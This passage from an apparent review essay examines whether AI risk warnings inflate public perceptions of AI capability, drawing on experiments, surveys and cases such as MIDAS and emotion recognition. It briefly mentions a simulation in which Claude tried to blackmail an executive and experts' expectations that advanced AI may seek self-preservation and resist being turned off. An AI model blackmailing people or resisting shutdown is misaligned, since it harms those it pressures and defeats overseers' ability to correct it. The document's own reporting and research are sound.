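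### The fallacy of AI functionality

In "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", Raji and colleagues found a less dramatic form of the same mistake in much of AI ethics. The fallacy is to assume that an AI system works because somebody has deployed it, and then to ask only whether it is fair, transparent or open to misuse. The mistake is easy to miss because these questions all sound critical.

For example, auditors of hiring software in the United States mainly check that it selects people from each protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They rarely check whether it can tell good workers from bad ones, so a program that picked applicants at random would normally pass.

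A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and Raji and colleagues note that American consumer protection law already lets regulators act against sellers who make misleading claims. One of their cases is MIDAS, an algorithm Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims, which wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A critic who had warned that MIDAS would let Michigan catch every cheat would have been wrong about the danger, which came from the algorithm's errors.

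Many such failures come from bad engineering, conditions that changed after launch, or sellers who lied. But Raji and colleagues argue that some tasks are impossible for any engineer. They call detecting criminality in a face conceptually impossible, because there is no such trait there to detect. Other tasks make sense but are practically impossible, because the necessary data does not exist.

People who study more advanced AI have taken up the point about products that don't work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists such products among the risks of general-purpose AI and adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of such risks.

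### Emotion recognition and predictive policing

Sharma calls systems that attempt such tasks "Impossible AI". Faception, an Israeli company, says it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist, and describes its method as "objective like blood testing". In 2018 the European Union began using a system at its borders that was supposed to detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements.

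Sharma names criti-hype as one of three barriers to regulating these systems in the United States, along with a political system that rarely passes technology laws and the difficulty of proving that a task is impossible. Sharma's example of criti-hype is Senator Merkley's fear that governments would use highly accurate emotion recognition to pick out dissidents.

According to Sharma, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on a similar worry, mass emotional manipulation. The first draft required little more from users of emotion recognition software than telling people about it and protecting their data. Legal scholars objected that this risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis. A large coalition of civil society groups then argued that the software could not do what its makers claimed. The software depends on Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that each feeling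 has a uniform outward expression, and researchers have repeatedly contradicted that theory.

The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, as well as the use of AI to infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. Sharma credits the campaigners, and the workplace ban is broader than anything Merkley's worry would have produced. But the Act exempts systems used to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, so the argument that the software does not work protected job applicants but not protesters. The exemption makes little sense if that argument is right. Sharma attributes such gaps to political compromise.

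Merkley could have made his point without granting that software can recognise anger. If police trust a program that cannot recognise it, they may arrest peaceful people because the program labelled them angry. Oregon's other senator, Ron Wyden, made roughly this argument in 2023 when he called emotion detection "bunk science".

"Impossible" is still a risky word. The lack of a uniform link between facial expressions and feelings is a good reason to doubt software that analyzes only faces, but it doesn't show that a system that also used a person's voice and situation would do no better than chance. Sharma accepts that the label is contentious. Critics usually need only the weaker claim that the vendor has not shown that the product works.

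The evidence that predictive policing is impossible is weaker. These systems forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Raji and colleagues argue that this would require accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police record only the crimes that people report or officers notice. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they record more crime there, and the program's forecasts direct them back. This flaw is serious, but it matters less for some crimes. Most owners report a stolen car because they want the insurance money, so a forecast of car theft might be useful. Raji and colleagues say only that such tools are "arguably" impossible.

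Critics of predictive policing have mostly called it discriminatory. This charge isn't necessarily criti-hype, because a critic who says the forecasts reflect where police patrol is also denying that they track crime. It becomes criti-hype when people assume the product would work if the bias were removed. Sharma says a US government advisory committee made this assumption when it discussed bias and data collection but never asked whether the predictions could be valid.

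In 2024 Wyden and other Democrats in Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing systems unless the systems were proven not to discriminate and met accuracy standards. A critic can ask for that without taking a view on how well the systems work.

### Whether AI can do people's jobs

In January 2024 Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic that "we're nowhere near the point where an AI can do your job". But he thought it was already easy to fool a boss into replacing people with a bot that would fail at the work, and that critics who predicted a "jobpocalypse" were making it easier.

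Fake automation was common enough to make this plausible. Doctorow mentions a humanoid robot at a Tesla presentation that turned out to be a person in a suit. Raji and colleagues describe ScaleFactor, a start-up that raised money by claiming its AI could replace small businesses' accountants. Dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

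Doctorow's view can be tested. If AI cannot do the work, firms that rely on it should see more of their output fail, and those that cut staff should eventually rehire them.

A study of programmers found evidence against the first prediction. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Developers may have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, so the real gain could be smaller. The developers were also working with AI, so the result does not show that the company could have managed without them.

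The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked beyond coding to what reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or roughly twice as much coding per release. Much of the extra code may never have shipped, or AI may have sped up the writing but left people to decide what to build, check it and find users for it. A vendor who advertised the 180% would be overselling, but a bot that raises releases by 30% is far from failing at the job.

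Call centres are a better place to look for replacement because the work is largely conversation. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, the month before Doctorow's article. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests that the chatbots contributed but does not prove it.

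A loss of about one job in twenty over almost three years matters to the people who held those jobs, but it is not a collapse in employment. Some places are still hiring. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association.

Doctorow can explain some of the decline, because he expected bosses to fire people by mistake. But employers who had replaced their staff with something useless would probably have noticed by now. A lasting decline is better explained by chatbots doing part of the work tolerably well.

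By late 2026, "nowhere near" understated what AI could do in programming, but the employment figures showed far less replacement of workers than predictions of mass replacement had implied. None of these studies measured whether frightening predictions helped sell AI to employers, so that part of Doctorow's argument remains a guess.

A critic could avoid both mistakes by discussing pay. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. That is a harm to identifiable people, and a critic can describe it without saying that AI will soon do everybody's work.

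### How the critics can defend themselves

A product can be oversold and harmful at the same time. Doctorow's 2018 column compares personal data to oily rags in a garage. He imagines Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, discovering that he can squeeze a little poor-quality oil out of the rags, which is profitable as long as someone else pays for the fires. In Doctorow's view, a file on one person similarly earns only a few dollars a year, because even an ad that works three times as well as before may still persuade fewer than one person in a hundred. But files on billions of people are very useful to blackmailers and secret police, so a critic can call Facebook dangerous without claiming that its ads work.

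This defence does not cover harms that happen only when people believe the sales pitch. Raji and colleagues describe how a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas anyway. A critic who complained at the time that voice recognition was becoming too good at catching people would have strengthened the belief that was causing the harm.

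Critics can also reply that AI systems sometimes gain capabilities that people had dismissed as hype. In 2022 Raji and colleagues said worries about language models spreading convincing misinformation centred on hyped accounts of what the models could do, though they called the threat credible. Doctorow wrote in 2018 that persuasion campaigns make tiny changes to public opinion over many years.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Most participants talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points compared with a control group. When the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, more than a third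 of the effect remained.

Giving the models personal information about the people they were talking to made them only 0.43 points more persuasive, which Zuboff's theory would not have predicted. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation. One version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

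Participants received a fee, so the experiment does not show that people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot in their own time. But they could collect the fee after two exchanges, and on average they continued for seven exchanges.

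## Experiments on whether warnings make AI seem more capable

If the audience claim is right, people who have just read a warning about AI should think it more capable than people who have read something else. Researchers have hardly begun to test this directly. Several experiments have measured how frightening texts about AI change people's opinions, but as of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given a large sample of the public either an extinction warning or a neutral text and then asked them how capable AI is in general.

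### What a direct test would look like

Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 adults and randomly assign each to read one of three articles of the same length. One article warns that AI could cause human extinction, another explains how chatbots work, and the third praises the latest model. Everyone then answers the same questions about what AI can do now, what it will be able to do in ten years, and how dangerous it is.

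The neutral article is a control, because people's answers can change after ten minutes of reading anything about AI. The article praising AI provides a comparison, because critics who call the warnings advertising presumably expect them to affect readers somewhat as praise does.

Researchers have to ask about capability separately from danger, and some of the capability questions should be about particular tasks, including ones that current systems can't do. The answers would then show whether a warning had informed people or led them to credit AI with abilities it lacks.

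Such a test needs a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' answers vary. A medium-sized difference of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, while a small one of 0.2 takes 400.

Researchers could also vary who signs the warning, because Doctorow's theory is that people believe a company's claims more readily when its opponents repeat them. (Work on which messages mobilise the public, such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is about a different question.)

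### The Doomsday packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to the public. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check that one reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers added a group who read what they called the Doomsday packet.

Hou and colleagues analyzed responses from 97 people in this group, all living in the United States and none with a background in computer science. The participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles. The articles were an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive.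 The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

The packet should have been a favorable test of the claim that warnings make AI seem more capable. It included the statement that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", so readers did not have to infer AI's capability from the danger.

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed answers would be if the packet had changed people's views with how probable they would be if it had not:

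BF = P(answers, if views changed) / P(answers, if views did not change)

A Bayes factor is the same kind of ratio that determines how much a listener should learn from a company's warning. A factor of 10 means that the answers are ten times as probable if views changed as if they stayed the same, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. An ordinary significance test cannot provide this kind of evidence that views stayed the same. By the convention that Hou and colleagues follow, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 or below 1/3 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 or below 1/10 is strong evidence.

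After reading the packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale (Bayes factor about 147,000). Their confidence in safety testing also fell (Bayes factor 36.87). These results agree with an earlier framing experiment that Hou and colleagues cite, in which an article about AI's risks made people expect more harm from AI and support its development less. That experiment did not measure how capable people thought AI was.

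Hou and colleagues did ask six questions about whether AI would match or replace people in various roles. The combined answers favoured no change by 7.01 to 1. Someone who had thought a change as likely as not should now be about 88% confident that there was none. Someone who had been 75% sure of a change should now be about 30% sure.

That calculation depends on how large a change one expects. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of the scale, or 12.5 percentage points on these questions, as a small but meaningful change. The 7.01 is therefore evidence against changes of roughly that size, and weaker evidence against tiny ones. A calculation from their figures gives an average change of zero, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

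The packet appeared to frighten people without making AI seem any better at human work. That would count against the theory that warnings advertise AI, but the result has several weaknesses.

### Problems with the comparison and the questions

Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, rather than with those of people who had read something else. This can be misleading, as their questions about losing control of AI show. Before reading, people were asked whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards, they were asked about more alarming ones, such as that humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell by 0.14 points, as if the packet had slightly reassured people.

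But Hou and colleagues also gave four other groups neutral material about AI, and agreement in those groups fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The most likely explanation is that the later statements were harder to agree with and the Doomsday packet kept agreement higher than it would otherwise have been.

The questions about human work were the same both times, so they do not have this problem. The combined measure also changed little in the neutral groups, from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of two. An informal comparison therefore gives the same result as the published one. Hou and colleagues assigned people to all five groups at random and have released their data, so anyone could make the comparison formally.

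A more serious problem is that the combined measure mixes questions about what AI will be able to do with questions about what people want. The table gives the change in the share of Doomsday readers who chose the answer more favourable to AI, counting only those who gave a definite answer.

| Question | Change (percentage points) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be at least as good as doctors in 10–20 years | −4 | 2.3 to 1 for no change |
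| Would rather have AI manage one's treatment | −6 | 1.3 to 1 for no change |
| AI will be at least as good as teachers in 10–20 years | +4 | 1.8 to 1 for no change |
| Would want AI to be children's main teacher | −4 | 1.4 to 1 for no change |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 | 2.6 to 1 for a change |
| AI is or will soon be an adequate substitute for human company | −3 | 1.9 to 1 for no change |
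| All six combined | 0 | 7.0 to 1 for no change |

Each question is inconclusive on its own, and the combined result looks firm partly because increases on some questions cancel out decreases on others. Answers to the two questions closest to measuring perceived capability, about doctors and teachers, moved by the same amount in opposite directions.

The best hint in favour of the audience claim is a nine-point rise in the expectation that AI will replace experts. The neutral groups changed by between minus three and plus four points. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 3% of the time. With 13 outcomes, though, one such result is not very surprising, and it is no longer significant once Hou and colleagues correct for the number of outcomes. The packet may have made people expect AI to replace experts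 while making them want it less as a doctor or teacher. A combined measure would hide that pattern, and a sample of 97 is too small to establish it.

The answers to these questions may also be hard to change. The neutral packet on language models included an OpenAI press release that compared the company's model to PhD students on difficult benchmarks. People who read the packet did not become noticeably more likely to think that AI would match or replace human workers either. Perhaps they already expected such progress, or perhaps claims about a current model have little bearing on what people expect for doctors in 2040. In the second case, the questions would miss an effect on how capable people think AI is now.

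Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and used an AI model to count the human-like terms in the descriptions. They report "strong evidence" that Doomsday readers used more such terms afterwards, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the thresholds in their appendix. They call a slightly larger factor, 2.893, weak a few lines later.

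### Does describing AI in human terms make it seem more capable?

The main part of the experiment is a fairer test because it compares randomly assigned groups. It is relevant to the objection by Gebru, Bender and colleagues that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what AI can do. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of the same articles. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

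The wording made little difference. Across 718 people, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, with odds of 9.17 to 1 for the combined measure of AI taking over human roles. The result for whether AI would be as good as teachers was inconclusive, though it leaned slightly towards an effect for language models alone. Hou and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, in a paper Bender co-wrote, also found that human-like language did not affect how much people trusted an AI system.

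People in the experiment read one set of articles on one occasion, whereas the public has heard AI described in human terms for years. Such slow effects are hard to test. But the experiment provides some evidence against an immediate effect, which matters for critics who object to a phrase because of what it does to readers.

### Extinction headlines

The strongest experimental evidence for the audience claim comes from a study that tested a different claim, made by some critics, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT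 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ between groups.

People who saw extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Those differences are 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the difference was 0.31, and it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

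The samples are large and the main effect appeared twice, so it is probably real. But participants rated how likely it was that "AI will cause or be capable of causing the described issue", which combines what AI can do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed several things. Unsurprisingly, people who had just read that AI could wipe out humanity became slightly more likely to agree that it could. The advertising theory, however, predicts that warnings make people think AI is better at the work they might pay for.

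The answers about present harms provide slightly more evidence that warnings make AI seem more capable. Extinction headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the effect in the third was smaller and not statistically significant after correction. Readers who think AI more capable of putting people out of work have probably raised their opinion of its abilities, but this isn't true of readers who think it more capable of making biased decisions, because making biased decisions means doing the job badly.

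Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how capable AI was of producing benefits and, in the second experiment, how powerful they thought it was. These answers would test the theory much better, but the main text of the article doesn't report how extinction headlines affected them. The data are public, so another researcher could check. But the control group read nothing, so any difference might come from reading about AI at all rather than from reading about extinction.

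### Distraction from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi set out to test whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent sign that they do. In the second experiment, extinction headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect just missed statistical significance after correction. When they repeated the measurement with more people, they found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the other direction. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

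In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right about people's worries, since worrying about extinction doesn't have to make someone worry less about deepfakes.

Critics such as Hanna and Bender can answer that legislative committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. If extinction takes up half of that time and space, present harms may get less attention even if voters care about them as much as before. The experiments do not measure this effect, but they do weaken the version of the complaint in which frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs.

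### An experiment on AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used almost the ideal design, but surveyed only 111 people, all with experience of AI research or engineering. Field randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which had helped spread the fear of grey goo, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

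The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, at least two of them about capability. Before reading, 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. AGI was defined in the survey as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If warnings make AI seem more capable, reading them should have raised agreement with the statement about existing methods and lowered agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about.

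Field found no significant shift from any of the readings. Concern about catastrophic risk trended slightly upwards, but too weakly to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the rule of thumb above, a study with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a short article.

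Experts are also hard to impress. When asked what was implausible in the reading, one expert complained that the writer extrapolated naively from a graph. For such a reader, a capability forecast makes a warning less believable, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

### Telling people that human-level AI is close

Many warnings now include a date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date matters. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. One group read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026. Two other groups read the same forecast with the date 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group was given no date.

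Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. This is close to asking how capable they thought AI was, since AI can presumably nearly do a job that it will take over in five years. Those who read about rapid progress moved their estimates somewhat earlier, but Menon and Zhang did not consider the change meaningful and described beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Only the version dated 2060 significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable than the others.

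This is some evidence against the audience claim. The texts stated outright that AI would soon be able to do most kinds of work, yet readers largely kept their own opinions. A warning about extinction only implies something similar, so it would probably affect these beliefs less. It might still affect them more, because frightening stories are memorable, but nobody has shown that it does.

### The Harvard audience

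A public event in March 2026 appeared to produce a much larger change. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their median estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

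The 20-point jump in the median is partly due to the answer format. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median rose 20 points when the middle person moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer as before. Estimates rose most among people who had known little about the subject, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

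The poll had no comparison group, and people who go to hear a writer discuss a book with that title are not typical. Their median answer before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. They may also have given higher answers after the talk out of politeness to the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

More importantly for the audience claim, nobody asked them about capability. Someone whose estimate rose to 70% may already have been 95% sure that superintelligence would arrive, and learned from the talk only that it would be harder to control than they had thought. This is quite possible, since Soares's argument is largely about control. The rise in perceived risk could come from a higher opinion of AI's abilities, a lower opinion of its makers' precautions, or both.

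### Telling people how good a model is

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, however, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) changed people's view of an AI model's capability by describing it differently. They gave 162 Americans a page about the model they were going to use, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page was accurate. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they would get, and the rest read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might believe it was GPT-5.

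Before typing anything, people in the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.33 among those who had read an accurate page and 4.79 in the undersold group. Unflattering descriptions therefore seem to have lowered opinions more than flattering ones raised them, and the gap of 0.13 between the oversold and accurate groups is small enough to be chance. This may be because many people already think so highly of AI that praise can't raise their opinion much.

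Morabito and colleagues then had everyone use the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The quality of their work depended on which model they had, not on what they had read about it. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups' impressions of the model narrowed with use but did not close.

The pages contained no warnings, so the experiment tested the effect of plain capability claims. It shows that a short text about a particular product can change how capable people think that product is. A null result on a question about doctors in 20 years' time therefore doesn't rule out an effect on how people see the chatbot they are using. The lasting gap also fits Doctorow's worry about bosses who are misled by a bot's reputation, although participants had only one session to find out what their model could do.

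## Surveys on whether people who fear AI also think it capable

Each experiment tested the effect of a single short text or event, but the public has been hearing warnings about AI for years. Surveys can measure the opinions people formed over that time. If warnings have made AI seem more capable, people who fear AI should, on average, think it more capable than other people do.

That pattern would not prove the audience claim, because people may have thought highly of AI before they feared it, or something else, such as using AI every day, may have caused both. Its absence would be some evidence against the claim, although an opposite influence could have hidden the effect.

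### Experts who see AI as a tool or as an agent

Field also surveyed the AI experts in the reading experiment about their beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

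Of the nine statements, these five correlated most strongly with one another. They are mainly about what an AI would tend to do, though stopping people from turning it off would also take some ability. Worried and unworried experts may therefore differ more in what they expect AI to try to do than in how capable they expect it to be.

Two other statements were about capability. The table shows average agreement with them, and with the statement that risks are overstated.

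| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers were the most worried and also rated AGI as more achievable than the other groups did, which fits the audience claim. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research. Industry staff were less worried than academics, but the two groups differed little on the capability statements, and those small differences went in opposite directions.

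The second statement is also a poor measure of perceived capability, because it combines distance and worry. According to Field, agreement with it correlated highly with the experts' other beliefs, but its correlation with concern is partly due to its mention of worry.

Field puts more weight on knowledge. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they have not read about it, but experts who were already worried may have read more.

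### What AI researchers worry about most

A much larger survey found a clearer link between the two beliefs. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI, and 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

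Researchers who expected more from AI were more likely to put existential risk or alignment first and less likely to put hype first. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% chose existential risk or alignment and 2% chose hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not.

But researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. High expectations of AI can evidently accompany eagerness as well as fear. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

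Only 3.4% of all the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned hype (5.1%). In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who sorted most of the answers concluded that researchers' concerns are far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. However, the 3.4% is a narrow count, because the team put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the five together cover at most 12% of answers.

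The result also depends on the question, which asked for a single worry. Someone may think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for probabilities instead, and according to Field, roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers said this survey was biased towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for forecasts hides how uncertain they are. Both results can still be right, because one ranks worries and the other estimates a risk.

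Opinion may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### Use of AI as a common cause

In June 2023 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Half the participants, chosen at random, first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

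People might disagree with the statement because they think AI is too weak to take over or because they think it is harmless, so their answers do not separate beliefs about capability from fear. The study found that lonelier and more neurotic people viewed AI's impact less favourably, while sociable and agreeable people viewed it more favourably. Some fear of AI may therefore come from temperament and have little to do with what people think AI can do.

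People who were more familiar with technology in general also took a more favourable view. Polls about AI in particular have found something different. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024 the figure was 36% for all adults but 49% for those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

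In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 1,110 American adults, people who used AI a lot were more likely than others to say it beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Among all respondents, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same.

Differences in AI use could therefore make fear and perceived capability correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose that 63% of 1,000 frequent users and 37% of 1,000 people who never use AI are worried, as in the 2023 poll. Suppose also that 60% of the users and 20% of the non-users are impressed by AI, and that within each group impressed people are no more worried than the rest.

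| | Impressed by AI | Worried among them | Not impressed | Worried among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 600 | 378 | 400 | 252 |
| Never use AI | 200 | 74 | 800 | 296 |
| Everyone | 800 | 452 (57%) | 1,200 | 548 (46%) |

A pollster who didn't account for how often people use AI would find that those impressed by it were 11 percentage points more likely to worry about it, and might attribute the difference to warnings about AI danger. The difference would disappear if the pollster compared people who use AI equally often.

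Political differences show the opposite pattern, since the party more impressed by AI was less worried about it. In the July poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than most of the public figures YouGov named. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

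These are averages for whole parties, and the most worried Democrats may still be the ones who consider AI most capable. Answers comparing AI with public figures also partly reflect what people think of those figures. In the survey, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 37% said it thinks better than Barack Obama.

### How concern and perceived capability have changed

Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks both whether Americans think AI is harmful and whether they think it is capable. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI does worse than humans fell by seven points for driving, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that drop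 was matched by a rise in the share who thought AI about as good as people, while the share who thought it better hardly changed.

Perceived capability therefore rose a little over three years, while concern fell and then returned to almost the same level. This makes a strong link between the two less likely, although national averages could hide one. Americans still thought AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both years, yet 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Many apparently expect employers to use AI for work they think people do better, which is close to what Doctorow feared.

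Fear of extinction has not closely followed AI's progress either. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In late 2024, the figure was 36% on a nearly identical question, although AI models had improved considerably by then.

Concern later rose again, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Neither warnings nor better products can explain this difference alone, since liberals and conservatives had access to both. The split may be recent, since an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

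A sudden rise in fear of AI in Britain looks more like an effect of warnings. In 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction. The share rose by 10 points in 2023, and YouGov (2023) linked the rise to the extinction statement of that May. But ChatGPT was spreading in the same period, and people may have been reacting to the product.

Comparing levels of fear across polls is risky because the questions vary so much. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% of whom ranked AI among their top two issues. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed the September warnings.

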